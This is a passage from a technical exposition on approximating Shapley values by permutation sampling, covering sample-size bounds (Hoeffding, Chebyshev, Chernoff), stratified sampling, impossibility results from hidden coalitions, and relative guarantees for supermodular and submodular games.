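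Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used this method to study the United States Electoral College in RAND's *Values of Large Games, IV* (1960). Liben-Nowell and colleagues note that the study contained no formal analysis of the error. Mann and Shapley calculated the values of the 51-player game exactly in *Values of Large Games, VI* (1962) and confirmed their earlier conclusion that the system favours the larger states. Castro, Gómez and Tejada developed the method for cooperative games in general in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues proved an error bound for simple games, in which every coalition is worth 0 or 1, in *Approximating power indices* (2009). Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues proved bounds for any game in which one knows the range or the variance of the contributions in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based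 Shapley Value Approximation* (2013).

### How many orders are enough

Suppose that all of a player's marginal contributions lie in an interval of width r. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits the probability that the average of m independent draws from such an interval is off by ε or more:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right)$$

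To keep the failure probability below δ, one sets the right-hand side to at most δ and takes logarithms, which gives 2mε²/r² ≥ ln(2/δ), or

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{r^2\,\ln(2/\delta)}{2\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With r = 1, an error of at most 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula requires 18,445 orders for any one player, however many players there are. Covering all n players at once means limiting each player's failure probability to δ/n, so that the probability of any failure is at most δ. This changes the 2/δ in the formula to 2n/δ and, for 100 players, raises the requirement to 41,471 orders. The same orders can be used for every player, because the failure probabilities can be added to bound the total even when the players' errors depend on one another. The total is about 4.1 million evaluations, or four seconds at a million coalitions a second.

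The user has to supply r. In a monotone game, a single query for v(N) is enough, because every contribution lies between 0 and v(N). If the worth is a predicted probability, and extra features can lower it as well as raise it, contributions can lie between −1 and 1. Then r is 2, and the number of orders required rises from 41,471 to about 166,000.

*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) limits a stricter measure of error, the square root of the sum of all players' squared errors. This stays below ε if each player's error is below ε/√n, which takes n times as many orders. For 100 players and ε = 0.01, the paper's bound is 16.6 million orders, 400 times the figure above. The stricter measure accounts for a factor of 100, and allowing contributions of either sign accounts for a factor of 4. In data valuation, the paper's application, each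 evaluation may mean training a model. The paper also proposes a method based on group testing, which tests pooled samples to find a few defective items. The method evaluates random coalitions and uses each result to estimate the differences in Shapley value between many pairs of players. The number of evaluations then grows as n(log n)² instead of n² log n.

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for the most widely spread contributions that fit in the interval, so it often requires more samples than necessary. Bachrach and colleagues tested it on random voting games with 10 to 13 players, small enough to calculate the true values, and ran the sampling 10,000 times per game. For an error of 0.025 and a failure rate of 2.5%, the formula requires 3,506 orders. In two of the games, with 10 and 12 players, the actual failure rates were 0.001% and 0.002%. In another 12-player game, sampling a quarter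 as many orders gave a failure rate of 1.1%. This is probably because the average player in a 12-player voting game is decisive in one order out of twelve, which gives a variance of 0.076, compared with a maximum of 0.25 for contributions between 0 and 1.

If the variance σ² is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives m ≥ σ²/(δε²). For a player who adds 1 in one order out of a hundred and 0 otherwise, σ² is 0.0099, so 1,980 orders are enough instead of the 18,445. If only the range r is known, σ² could be as large as r²/4, and Chebyshev's inequality then requires 50,000 orders. Maleki (2015), in *Addressing The Computational Issues of the Shapley Value*, calculates that Hoeffding's bound is better in that case whenever δ is below about 0.23.

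All these bounds cover only the error from sampling, not any error in the worths. *MeClear* (2026), which uses permutation sampling to score the stored memories of a language-model agent, proves its finite-sample bound for a fixed set of estimated worths. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) addresses a related problem in data valuation, where each player's dataset is itself a random draw. The Shapley value then varies from draw to draw, and sampling more orders does not reduce that variation.

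### Errors as large as the values

Suppose that 100 features have Shapley values that sum to 1, so the average value is 0.01. Sampling the 41,471 orders guarantees an error of at most 0.01, so the estimate for an average feature could be zero or twice its true value. The guarantee does not ensure a correct ranking either. Bachrach and colleagues rank players by the centres of their confidence intervals, and the ranking is reliable only where the intervals do not overlap. At this level of error, a feature with a value of 0.015 may be ranked below one with a value of 0.005.

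Estimating an average feature's Shapley value to within 10% requires an error of at most 0.001. By Hoeffding's formula, that takes a hundred times as many sampled orders as an error of 0.01, or about 1.8 million for a single feature and 4.1 million for all 100.

For monotone games there is a better bound. If a contribution X lies between 0 and r, then X² is at most rX. Taking averages, the variance is at most r times the Shapley value φ. A player with a small value therefore has a small variance too. Putting this into Chebyshev's inequality, with an error of ηφ, gives

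$$m \;\ge\; \frac{r}{\delta\,\eta^2\,\phi_i}$$

for a relative error of η. For a single feature with a value of at least 0.01, a 10% error and 95% confidence, that is 200,000 orders. Maleki and colleagues give a bound of a similar kind for players whose range is large compared with their value, although they leave its constants unspecified.

When n players share a fixed total, the average value falls only as 1/n, so a polynomial number of sampled orders is enough for a relative guarantee on players of average value. Players far below the average need many more. By the same formula, a player with a value of one millionth would need 2 billion orders, and nobody knows in advance which players have such small values.

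### The normal approximation

Castro and colleagues derived their error bound from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed. At 95% confidence, the bound is m ≥ 1.96²σ²/ε², which is 9,604 orders for ε = 0.01 and the largest possible variance of 1/4. That is about half as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

The saving loses the guarantee, because the theorem describes the limit as m goes to infinity. For any finite m, the distribution of the average may differ from the normal one by an unknown amount. Suppose a player adds 1 in one order out of 10,000 and nothing in the rest, so that its Shapley value is 0.0001. In 90% of runs with 1,000 orders, every recorded contribution is 0. The sample variance is then also 0, and the usual 95% interval shrinks to the single point 0, which misses the true value. The 95% interval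 therefore fails at least 90% of the time. In those same runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of 0.043 on either side of 0, which contains the true value but is too wide to be informative.

The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the normal approximation, but Maleki and colleagues point out that using it requires information about the distribution of contributions that we don't have for an arbitrary game. When contributions are spread fairly evenly, the approximation is good after a few hundred sampled orders. Bachrach and colleagues still avoided the approximation, because small errors in the confidence level accumulate when the intervals of many players are combined into a ranking.

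### Stratifying by coalition size

Some of the variation between a player's contributions comes merely from how early or late the player joins, and one can remove it by design. Stratified sampling divides a population into groups, or strata, samples each separately, and combines the results. Here the strata are the coalition sizes. A player is equally likely to join in any position, so its Shapley value is the plain average of n stratum means:

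$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \bigl(\text{average contribution of } i \text{ to coalitions of size } k\bigr)$$

In the majority vote among three voters, a voter's contribution depends only on its position, so one draw from each stratum gives exactly 1/3, whereas three random orders can give anything from 0 to 1. In the game of A, B and C, player A always adds 6 on joining first and 0 on joining last, so only its contribution on joining second varies. One draw from each stratum gives an estimate of 2 or 4, with a standard error of 1, compared with 1.73 for three random orders.

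For strata of equal size, the best allocation of draws is proportional to the standard deviation within each stratum. Maleki did not know the standard deviations, so he calculated the range of each stratum and allocated draws in proportion to the square of the range. This amounts to using the variance, which is not optimal. If two equal strata have standard deviations of 1 and 3, dividing the draws 1 to 9 gives the same overall variance as dividing them equally, while the optimal division of 1 to 3 makes it 20% smaller.

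Maleki tested stratification on three games. In the first, 100 wind farms sell their next day's output jointly and pay penalties for forecasting errors. In the second, 150 producers pool their inputs, and a coalition is worth the square of its total input. In the third, 100 types of aircraft share the cost of a runway, and a coalition's worth is the cost of the most demanding type in it. He used up to 26,492 samples per player and four ways of forming strata. One was by coalition size. The other three each used a different set of five players and put coalitions in the same stratum if they contained the same members of that set, which makes 32 strata. The reductions in standard error compared with simple random sampling were:

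| Strata | Wind farms | Pooled inputs | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five players from the start of the list | 9% | 1% | 16% |
| Five players from the middle | 53% | 3% | 97% |
| Five players from the end | 77% | 6% | 97% |
| Coalition size | 68% | 71% | 74% |

Maleki reports the average of the twelve results, 48%, but they vary from 1% to 97%. Stratifying by size was the only method that worked well in all three games. The percentages compare upper limits on the standard error, calculated from the ranges, not errors he measured against true values.

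In these games, Maleki finds the range of a stratum by sorting the players once, by the variance of their output or the size of their input. The extreme coalitions of each size are then at the two ends of the list. In an arbitrary game, finding the range would require checking every coalition of that size. Maleki and colleagues had earlier assumed only that a coalition's worth lies between two fixed multiples of its size. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes the resulting problem of choosing the number of draws m_k for each size k to minimize the sum of (k + 1)/√m_k over all sizes. The solution makes m_k proportional to (k + 1)^(2/3), so with 100 players the largest coalitions get about 22 times as many draws as the empty one.

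Another option is to use part of the budget to estimate the variation within each stratum, then allocate the rest accordingly. Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, report average gains of around 30% from stratification with optimum allocation. Such gains should be compared per evaluation, because a draw from one player's stratum takes two evaluations and serves only that player, while a random order yields one contribution per player for about n evaluations. With the same number of evaluations, the stratified method therefore has half as many draws per player, and it must reduce the standard error for a given number of draws by 29% to match the accuracy of random orders.

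*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) avoids this problem. For each player and coalition size, its method separately averages the worths of coalitions with and without the player, so a single evaluation can improve every player's estimate. If the variances within these groups stay bounded, the mean squared error after T evaluations is on the order of log n/(T − n log n). Permutation sampling covers only about T/n orders in T evaluations, so its mean squared error is proportional to n/T.

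### Other ways of choosing the sample

Pairing each random order with its reverse is a simpler way to reduce the variance. In the game of A, B and C, player A comes before B in exactly one of the two orders, so each pair's estimate for A is exactly 3. But in the majority vote, a voter in the middle of an order is also in the middle of its reverse, so the second order adds no information and the variance is twice that of the same number of independent orders. Mitchell and colleagues also select orders that are well spread out over all permutations. For one such method, under mild conditions, the error falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m. In their experiments on machine-learning models, the new methods had smaller errors than existing ones with the same number of evaluations.

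Some sampling methods give biased estimates. Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that a Shapley value is the integral, for q from 0 to 1, of the player's expected contribution to a coalition that each other player joins independently with probability q. Owen sampling estimates this expected contribution at fixed values of q and approximates the integral from those estimates. For the three-voter majority, the expected contribution is 2q(1 − q), and its integral is 1/3. The trapezoid rule with q at 0, 1/2 and 1 gives 1/4 on average, no matter how many coalitions one samples at each point, and adding points at 1/4 and 3/4 raises this only to 0.3125. Pollmann and Staudacher (2026), in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, explain this bias and propose unbiased alternatives.

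### One hidden coalition

Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove that no sampling scheme can give a relative guarantee for all games, even when limited to monotone games in which any two disjoint coalitions are worth at least as much together as apart (a property called superadditivity).

The proof uses two almost identical games. The first has an even number n of players, one of whom is player i. A coalition of more than n/2 players is worth 1, and a coalition of fewer than n/2 is worth 0. A coalition of exactly n/2 players is worth 1 if it excludes i and 0 if it includes i. The game is monotone, and it is superadditive because two disjoint coalitions can never both be worth 1. Player i adds nothing to any coalition. If i joins n/2 − 1 or fewer others, the resulting coalition is still worth 0, and any coalition of n/2 or more others is already worth 1. The Shapley value of i is therefore 0.

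The second game differs in one coalition B, which consists of n/2 players other than i. Its worth is 0 instead of 1. The game is still monotone and superadditive, but player i now adds 1 on joining B, and its Shapley value is

$$\frac{(n/2)!\,(n/2-1)!}{n!} \;=\; \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{n/2}}.$$

With 20 players, B is one of 92,378 possible coalitions, and the value of i in the second game is 1/1,847,560, or about 5.4 × 10⁻⁷. An algorithm with a relative guarantee must return exactly 0 for player i in the first game. If it has not queried B, its queries have the same results in the second game, so it again returns 0, a relative error of 100%. A deterministic algorithm therefore has to query every coalition that could be B.

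Letting the algorithm make random choices does not help much. Suppose it succeeds with probability at least 3/4 on every game, and B is chosen at random. With Q queries, its chance of finding B is at most Q/92,378. Unless it finds B, it behaves as it does in the first game, where it returns 0 with probability at least 3/4. In the second game it may return 0 with probability at most 1/4, so its chance of finding B must be at least 1/2, which requires at least 46,189 queries. A computer can make that many, but with 100 players the minimum is about 2.5 × 10²⁸.

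As with weighted majority games, loosening the tolerance makes no difference. The impossibility result for those games depended on P ≠ NP, but this one holds even if P = NP, because the algorithm lacks the information it needs.

The range of a player's contributions is not, in general, the difference between what it adds to the empty coalition and what it adds to the coalition of all other players. Maleki states this as a rule for superadditive games, but the second game is a counterexample. Player i adds 0 to both coalitions, so the rule gives a range of 0 and calls for no samples, although i adds 1 to B. The rule does hold for supermodular games.

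### When the range is unknown

An error of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ is harmless if one needs only an additive guarantee, but the error is sure to stay that small only if the hidden coalition is worth no more than 1. Suppose instead that there are 20 players and every coalition is worth 0, except possibly one coalition of ten worth 1,847,560. If there is such a coalition, its members have Shapley values of 1 and everyone else has −1. If there isn't, all the values are 0. An algorithm that makes 1,000 queries has at most about a 0.5% chance of finding a randomly chosen coalition of ten, so it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. If the hidden coalition were worth 1,000 times as much, the algorithm could not guarantee an error below 500.

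Permutation sampling is still unbiased in this game, since the estimate for a given member averages to the correct value of 1 over all runs, but practically no single run gives an answer near 1. With 1,000 orders, the estimate is almost always 0, and about once in 1,850 runs it is around 1,848.

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply here unless r is known, and no small number of queries can reveal it. Maleki and colleagues therefore assume some information about the contributions, since an arbitrary game gives no basis for a bound. In a monotone game, v(N) can serve as r. But multiplying all worths in the tie-breaking games by 1,847,560 makes player i's value either 0 or 1, and again no algorithm can tell which with few queries. Hoeffding's formula still gives a correct number of orders for an error of 0.4, but because r is nearly two million, that number is about 39 trillion.

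### Limits on additive accuracy

When every coalition is worth 0 or 1, random sampling always provides the additive guarantee. Bachrach and colleagues studied how much this guarantee could be improved. They proved limits on the improvement for the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, because it is easier to analyse than the Shapley value.

Without randomness, guaranteeing even modest accuracy takes exponentially many queries. A version of their construction has one special player and 100 others. Any coalition with more than 50 of the others wins, and any with fewer than 50 loses. With exactly 50, a coalition loses without the special player, and adding that player either never makes it win or does so for exactly half of these coalitions. The special player's Banzhaf value is 0 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. A deterministic algorithm may query only coalitions that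 lose either way for 5 × 10²⁸ queries, so it cannot guarantee an error below 0.02 with fewer. Random sampling guarantees an error of 0.019 with 95% confidence from about 5,100 coalitions, because random draws do not systematically miss the coalitions that the special player turns into winners.

In the same games, the special player's Shapley value is either 0 or 1/202, so no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.0024 without exponentially many queries. Permutation sampling achieves that error with about 320,000 orders.

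For any polynomial p, sampling can achieve an additive error of 1/p(n) with a number of samples proportional to p(n)². Bachrach and colleagues prove that no randomized algorithm can reach errors that shrink faster than every polynomial, such as 2^(−√n), with polynomially many queries. Their proof makes one player critical in a few randomly chosen coalitions, just enough to give that player a Banzhaf value of the target size. If that value is 10⁻¹² with 100 other players, a billion queries have about a 1% chance of finding any of those coalitions. The result leaves open whether another method could reduce the number of queries by a large constant factor or a power of n.

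### Budgets fixed in advance

The impossibility of a general relative guarantee concerns the order in which one chooses the budget and the game. For any one game, permutation sampling eventually reaches any relative error on every player with a nonzero value. By Chebyshev's inequality, it is enough to have

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\delta\,\eta^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\phi_i}\right)^{2}$$

orders for a relative error of η. What does not exist is a number of queries, polynomial in n and 1/η, that is enough for all games. In the tie-breaking game with 20 players and a hidden coalition, the formula gives 3.7 billion orders for a 10% error, whereas querying every coalition takes about a million evaluations.

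The number of samples needed for a relative guarantee depends on the ratio of the standard deviation of a player's marginal contributions to its Shapley value. In general games, this ratio has no polynomial bound, and it can be large even when every sampled contribution is zero. A relative guarantee therefore requires a property of the game that bounds the ratio before sampling begins. Submodularity and supermodularity can provide such a bound in monotone games.

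## Submodular and supermodular games: a guaranteed approximation

In a monotone game that is supermodular or submodular, permutation sampling needs only polynomially many orders in n to give a relative guarantee for every player, however small its value. This is because each player contributes most when it joins last in a supermodular game, or first in a submodular one. A random order puts the player in that position with probability 1/n, so its average contribution is at least 1/n of its largest. Liben-Nowell and colleagues proved the guarantee for supermodular games in 2012, and almost the same argument covers submodular ones.

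### The player who joins last

Liben-Nowell and colleagues list the bankruptcy game as one example of a supermodular game. The players are creditors of an estate that is too small to pay them all. A coalition is worth whatever is left after everyone outside it has received their full claim, or 0 if nothing is left. Suppose the estate is 200 and three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300. The second and third creditors together are worth 200 − 100 = 100, all three are worth 200, and every other coalition is worth 0. The first creditor adds 100 when it joins last and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is 100/3 ≈ 33.3. The other two get 83.3 each.

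For the general proof, let X be the contribution of a player i in a random order, φ the player's Shapley value and M its largest possible contribution. In a supermodular game, M is v(N) − v(N \ {i}), which the player contributes when it joins last. This happens with probability 1/n, and by monotonicity its contributions in the other positions are at least 0, so φ ≥ M/n, or M ≤ nφ. For the first creditor, M and nφ are both 100. For the second, M is 200 and nφ is 250.

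As in any monotone game, X² is at most MX, so the limit on M also limits the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[X^2] \le M\,\mathbb{E}[X] \le n\phi^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] - \phi^2 \le (n-1)\,\phi^2.$$

The average over m independent orders has a variance of at most (n − 1)φ²/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that it misses φ by εφ or more is at most

$$\frac{(n-1)\,\phi^2/m}{\varepsilon^2\phi^2} \;=\; \frac{n-1}{m\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

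Adding up this probability over all n players gives n(n − 1)/(mε²), which equals 1/4 when m = 4n(n − 1)/ε². With that many orders, all n estimates are within a relative error of ε with probability at least 3/4. (Dividing by φ² requires φ > 0, but if φ is 0, the player never contributes anything and its estimate is exactly 0.)

Small Shapley values cause no difficulty here because the Shapley value cancels out of the last formula. In a general monotone game with v(N) = 1, the earlier formula gave 2 billion orders for estimating a value of one millionth to within 10% with 95% confidence. If the game is also supermodular and has 100 players, 198,000 orders are enough for that player or any other, with the 95% confidence applying to each player separately.

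To raise the probability above 3/4, Liben-Nowell and colleagues repeat the procedure a number of times proportional to log(1/δ) and take each player's median estimate. If more than half of the runs are accurate, so are the medians. The medians may not add up to v(N), so they are then rescaled, which can increase the error. If every median is within 10%, the rescaled values are only guaranteed to be within about 22%. The ε used in each run must therefore be smaller than the final target.

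### Diminishing returns and the dual game

In a monotone submodular game, player i makes its largest contribution, v({i}), when it joins first. This also happens with probability 1/n, so M ≤ nφ again, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

One can also derive the submodular result from the supermodular one by way of the dual game, in which a coalition is worth what the full group would lose without it:

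$$v^*(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S).$$

In the dual of the game of A, B and C, A and B are worth 0 each alone, because either can replace the other, and 6 together. C is still worth 4 alone. The duplicates have become complements, but their Shapley values are still 3 each. In general, a player who joins S in the dual game contributes what it would contribute in the original game by joining all the other players outside S. Each player therefore contributes the same amount in any given order in the dual as in the reverse order in the original. Since an order and its reverse are equally likely, the Shapley values are the same.

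Taking the dual preserves monotonicity and, as *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) notes, turns supermodular games into submodular ones and vice versa. After one query for v(N), each query to the dual takes one query to the original. Any algorithm for monotone supermodular games therefore works for monotone submodular games with at most one extra query, and any proof that no such algorithm exists for one class also applies to the other.

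Liben-Nowell and colleagues state that an efficient relative approximation requires both monotonicity and supermodularity, but they prove only that monotonicity is not enough by itself. Their counterexample, the tie-breaking game with one hidden coalition, is neither supermodular nor submodular, so it does not rule out an efficient relative approximation for submodular games.

### The error in the published proof

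The authors later added notes to their online copy of the paper saying that one step of the original proof was wrong, but they don't identify the step. They believe the theorem is essentially correct, and they refer readers to Maleki's 2015 thesis for a correct proof of a version of it.

The original proof bounds the variance of X using the claim that it is at most the variance of Y, a variable that equals nφ with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Maleki had objected that a variable confined to a given range has its largest variance when it takes the two extreme values with probability 1/2 each, so Y might have less variance than X.

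Maleki's statement about ranges is correct, but his extreme case is impossible because X and Y also have the same mean. Suppose a player's contributions lie between 0 and 10 and average 1. A variable that is 0 or 10 with equal probability has a variance of 25, but its mean is 5. With a mean of 1, the variance is at most 9, which occurs when the variable is 10 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise. The inequality E[X²] ≤ M·E[X] proves this in general. The disputed step is therefore valid, and the theorem holds with the original number of orders.

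Maleki's own theorem guarantees an additive error. By Chebyshev's inequality, r²/(4δε²) orders suffice, where r is the range of a player's contributions. This formula does not contain n, which he considered an advantage, but r can grow with n. A relative error of η requires ε = ηφ, and r can be as large as nφ, so the formula gives up to n²/(4δη²) orders for one player. With 100 players, that is about 25 times as many as the (n − 1)/(δη²) from the argument above. His theorem also leads to an FPRAS for monotone supermodular games, but a slower one.

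### The worst case and the cost

The bound on the variance is the best possible, because a model with n identical features attains it. Each feature carries the same information as all of them together, so every nonempty coalition has the same worth, say 1. The first feature to join contributes 1 and the rest contribute 0. Each feature's Shapley value φ is therefore 1/n, its largest contribution is n times that, and the variance of its contribution is (1/n)(1 − 1/n) = (n − 1)φ².

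For a relative error of 10%, the formula 4n(n − 1)/ε² gives 152,000 orders for 20 players, or about 3 million evaluations. Exact computation takes fewer, because there are only about a million coalitions. With 30 players, sampling takes about 10 million evaluations, against 1.07 billion for exact computation. Sampling needs fewer evaluations starting at 22 players.

Most of this cost comes from the proof technique. With 20 identical features and 152,000 orders, the standard error of each estimate is only 1.1% of the true value, even though these features have the largest variance the theorem allows. Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance. A Chernoff bound also uses the fact that the contributions are independent between orders and lie between 0 and M. For ε up to 1, it gives

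$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\phi-\phi| \ge \varepsilon\phi\bigr) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2 m\,\phi}{3M}\right) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2 m}{3n}\right).$$

To cover all n players with a failure probability of at most δ, one needs

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{3n\,\ln(2n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a 10% error and a success probability of 3/4, the numbers of evaluations are:

| Players | All coalitions | Sampling, by Chebyshev | Sampling, by Chernoff |
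|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 3.04 million | 0.61 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 10.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 396 million | 20 million |

Higher confidence also requires relatively little extra computation. For 100 players, going from 75% to 95% raises the number of evaluations from 20 million to 25 million. This doesn't require taking medians, so the estimates still add up to v(N).

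Chan, Kuang and Xue (2024), in *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games*, point out that a Chernoff bound improves on the analysis by Liben-Nowell and colleagues, and describe this as reducing the number of orders from n² to n. Part of that difference arises because their figure is for a single player, while the older one covers all players at once. Chebyshev's inequality also gives a number proportional to n for a single player. The Chernoff bound reduces the number for all players from n² to n log n.

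In general, permutation sampling needs at least on the order of n log n sampled orders for n features. Suppose the features are identical, so that only the first one in each order adds value. The estimate for a feature then stays at 0, a relative error of 100%, until that feature has come first at least once. With 100 features, it takes 519 orders on average for every feature to come first, and this number grows as n log n. Other methods can avoid this problem. For example, stratifying by coalition size gives the exact values in this game with one draw per stratum.

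### An application to research assessment

Lupia, Mendicelli and colleagues (2017), in *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems*, applied these methods to the researchers of Sapienza University of Rome. In Italy's research assessment for 2011–2014, a university submitted up to two publications per researcher, and each publication could count for only one of its authors. The worth of a group of researchers is the highest total score its members can reach under these rules. Lupia and colleagues started with 3,562 researchers, set aside those whose scores did not depend on anyone else's, and split the rest into groups that shared no publications with one another. The largest group had 685 members.

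The game is submodular, because co-authors compete for the same publications, although the paper calls it supermodular. In a small example in the paper, two players are worth 3 each and 5 together, whereas supermodularity would require at least 6. The paper's method for bounding the Shapley values from above and below also assumes that a player's contribution falls as the coalition grows. The mislabelling doesn't matter, because the sampling guarantee holds for both kinds of game.

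For a relative error of 5% with 99% confidence, the formula they used, n(n − 1)/(δε²), gives 18.7 billion orders for the group of 685. They estimated that this would take 3.33 years on 24 parallel threads, so they used Hoeffding's inequality instead, with each researcher's own range of contributions. They then used a lower bound on each Shapley value to convert the additive error into a relative one. The sampling took 11.75 hours, and calculating the lower bounds took about another 160 hours.

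The Chernoff formula would have given 9.7 million orders for the same guarantee. Processing them would take about 15 hours if the running time is proportional to the number of orders, and this method doesn't require calculating lower bounds.

The actual errors were also much smaller than the guaranteed limit. Lupia and colleagues ran the original scheme with a guarantee of 30% on groups of 15, 23 and 26 researchers, for which they could compute exact values. The largest errors were 1%, 0.15% and 0.01% respectively.

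### Limits on deterministic algorithms and on accuracy

A deterministic algorithm can roughly estimate player i's Shapley value with two queries. In a monotone submodular game, the value lies between v({i})/n and v({i}), so v({i})/√n is within a factor of √n of it, or a factor of 10 for 100 players. Random sampling can get arbitrarily close in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε, but Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can.

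The proof uses a game with an even number of players, n, in which a coalition S is worth 2|S| − n if it has more than n/2 members, and 0 otherwise. The players are interchangeable and v(N) is n, so each has a Shapley value of 1. Raising the worth of any selection of coalitions with exactly n/2 members from 0 to 1 keeps the game monotone and supermodular. A player then adds 0 to a coalition with fewer than n/2 − 1 members, 0 or 1 to one with n/2 − 1, 1 or 2 to one with n/2, and 2 to any larger one, so its contribution never falls as the coalition grows.

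If the selection consists of all the coalitions of n/2 members that include player i, the value of i rises from 1 to 1 + 1/n. With 100 players, the value rises to 1.01, and the selection contains 5 × 10^28 coalitions. Suppose a deterministic algorithm finds that every coalition of 50 it queries is worth 0. Unless it has queried a substantial fraction of the coalitions of 50 that include i, the value of i could still be 1 or almost 1.01, so the algorithm cannot guarantee a relative error of at most 0.4%. Sampling about 125 million random orders achieves that accuracy for all players with a probability of 3/4.

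This does not rule out a deterministic algorithm that takes polynomial time for a fixed error such as 10% but whose running time grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε. Liben-Nowell and colleagues leave open whether such an algorithm exists.

Randomized algorithms have a limit too. Suppose we raise the values of a few randomly chosen coalitions of n/2 members that include player i, just enough to increase i's Shapley value from 1 to 1 + ε. These make up a fraction nε of all such coalitions. With 100 players and ε = 10^−9, that is one in ten million, so a million queries have at most a 10% chance of finding one. The number of queries needed to detect the difference must therefore grow at least as fast as 1/(nε). As a result, no randomized algorithm can reach an error that shrinks faster than every inverse polynomial in n, such as 2^−n, in polynomial time. Permutation sampling does not match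 this lower bound, because the number of orders it samples grows as 1/ε². One more correct digit takes a hundred times as many orders, while the lower bound rises only tenfold.

Through the dual game, both limits also apply to monotone submodular games.

### Contributions that cancel out

The proof of the guarantee needs monotonicity, but only to rule out negative contributions. It therefore doesn't apply to the cut function of a graph, which is submodular but not monotone. In this game, the players are the nodes, and a coalition is worth the number of links between its members and the nodes outside it. The function isn't monotone because the full group has no links to the outside and is worth 0.

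In a star, a central node is linked to d other nodes, called leaves, and there are no other links. If k leaves are already in the coalition when the centre joins, the cut changes from their k links to the d − k links between the centre and the remaining leaves. The centre therefore contributes d − 2k, which ranges from +d if it joins first to −d if it joins last. Every position is equally likely, so these contributions average to 0. A leaf contributes +1 if it joins before the centre and −1 if it joins after, which also averages to 0.

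With 100 leaves, the centre's contributions have a standard deviation of 58. An estimate of its Shapley value from 10,000 orders still has a standard error of 0.58, and because the true value is 0, any estimate other than exactly 0 violates a relative guarantee. If the centre adds a bonus of 0.01 to every coalition it joins, its Shapley value becomes 0.01 and the game is still submodular, but it would take 3.4 billion orders to bring the standard error down to 10% of that value.

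Cut functions are a problem for sampling, but their Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. Each link is a separate game in which the first end to join adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so every Shapley value is 0 in any graph. To show that no algorithm works for all supermodular games without monotonicity, Liben-Nowell and colleagues start from the earlier game in which every player has a value of 1 and subtract |S| from the worth of every coalition S. All the Shapley values become 0. The game is still supermodular but no longer monotone, because a player who joins first contributes −1. They then raise the worth of one hidden coalition of n/2 members by 1, which gives its members positive values and everyone else negative ones. With 20 players, the values are ±1/1,847,560. To tell them from 0, an algorithm has to find the hidden coalition among 184,756 candidates, a number that grows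 exponentially with n. As with the tie-breaking game, this rules out every relative guarantee.

### Shifting the game

One can always restore monotonicity by adding a fixed amount to each player's contributions. For a supermodular game, Liben-Nowell and colleagues subtract from the worth of each coalition what its members are worth alone:

$$v_Z(S) = v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} v(\{i\}).$$

A player who joins first now contributes 0. A player's contribution never falls as the coalition grows, so a player who joins later contributes at least 0. The shifted game is therefore monotone, and it is still supermodular, so the sampling guarantee applies. Player i's Shapley value is v({i}) lower in the shifted game, so one can add v({i}) back to the estimate. For a submodular game, one instead subtracts each player's contribution on joining last, which is its smallest contribution.

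The relative guarantee then applies to the shifted value, which is the player's Shapley value minus what it is worth alone. This can be a much weaker guarantee. Liben-Nowell and colleagues give the example of a network in which each node pays an activation cost c and gains a benefit b for every neighbour in the coalition. A node with 10 neighbours has a Shapley value of 10b − c, which is 0.1 if b is 1 and c is 9.9. The shift removes the activation cost, so the shifted value is 10, and a 10% error in it is 1, or ten times the Shapley value. In the star with 100 leaves, the centre has a shifted value of 100. If c is also 100, its Shapley value is 0, and a 10% guarantee allows any estimate from −10 to 10.

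In other games, the shifted value is the more natural quantity. *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (Jimbo and Matsui, 2026) studies customers who share the cost of the cheapest network that connects them to a common source. Suppose connecting the first customer to the source costs 1, connecting the second costs 4, and connecting the two to each other costs 2. The second customer can connect through the first, so serving both costs 3. The first customer adds 1 to the cost when it joins first and −1 when it joins second, so its share is 0, even though it affects the cost in both orders. Jimbo and Matsui shift to the savings game, in which a coalition is worth the sum of its members' separate costs minus their joint cost. The two customers save 5 − 3 = 2 together, or 1 each. A 10% error in the first customer's saving is an error of 0.1 in a cost share of 0,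 so the relative guarantee for the savings is only an additive guarantee for the costs.

Liben-Nowell and colleagues describe another way to make a supermodular game monotone, by letting players opt out. A coalition's worth becomes the largest worth of any of its subsets, which takes polynomial time to find if the original game is supermodular. But this is a different game, and its Shapley values have no simple relation to the original ones. In the network with activation costs, take a centre with two leaves, b = 1 and c = 1.2. The original values are 0.8 for the centre and −0.2 for each leaf. All three nodes together are worth 0.4, but no smaller coalition has a positive worth. With opting out, the smaller coalitions are therefore worth 0, and each node gets about 0.13.

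### The ratio of the largest contribution to the average

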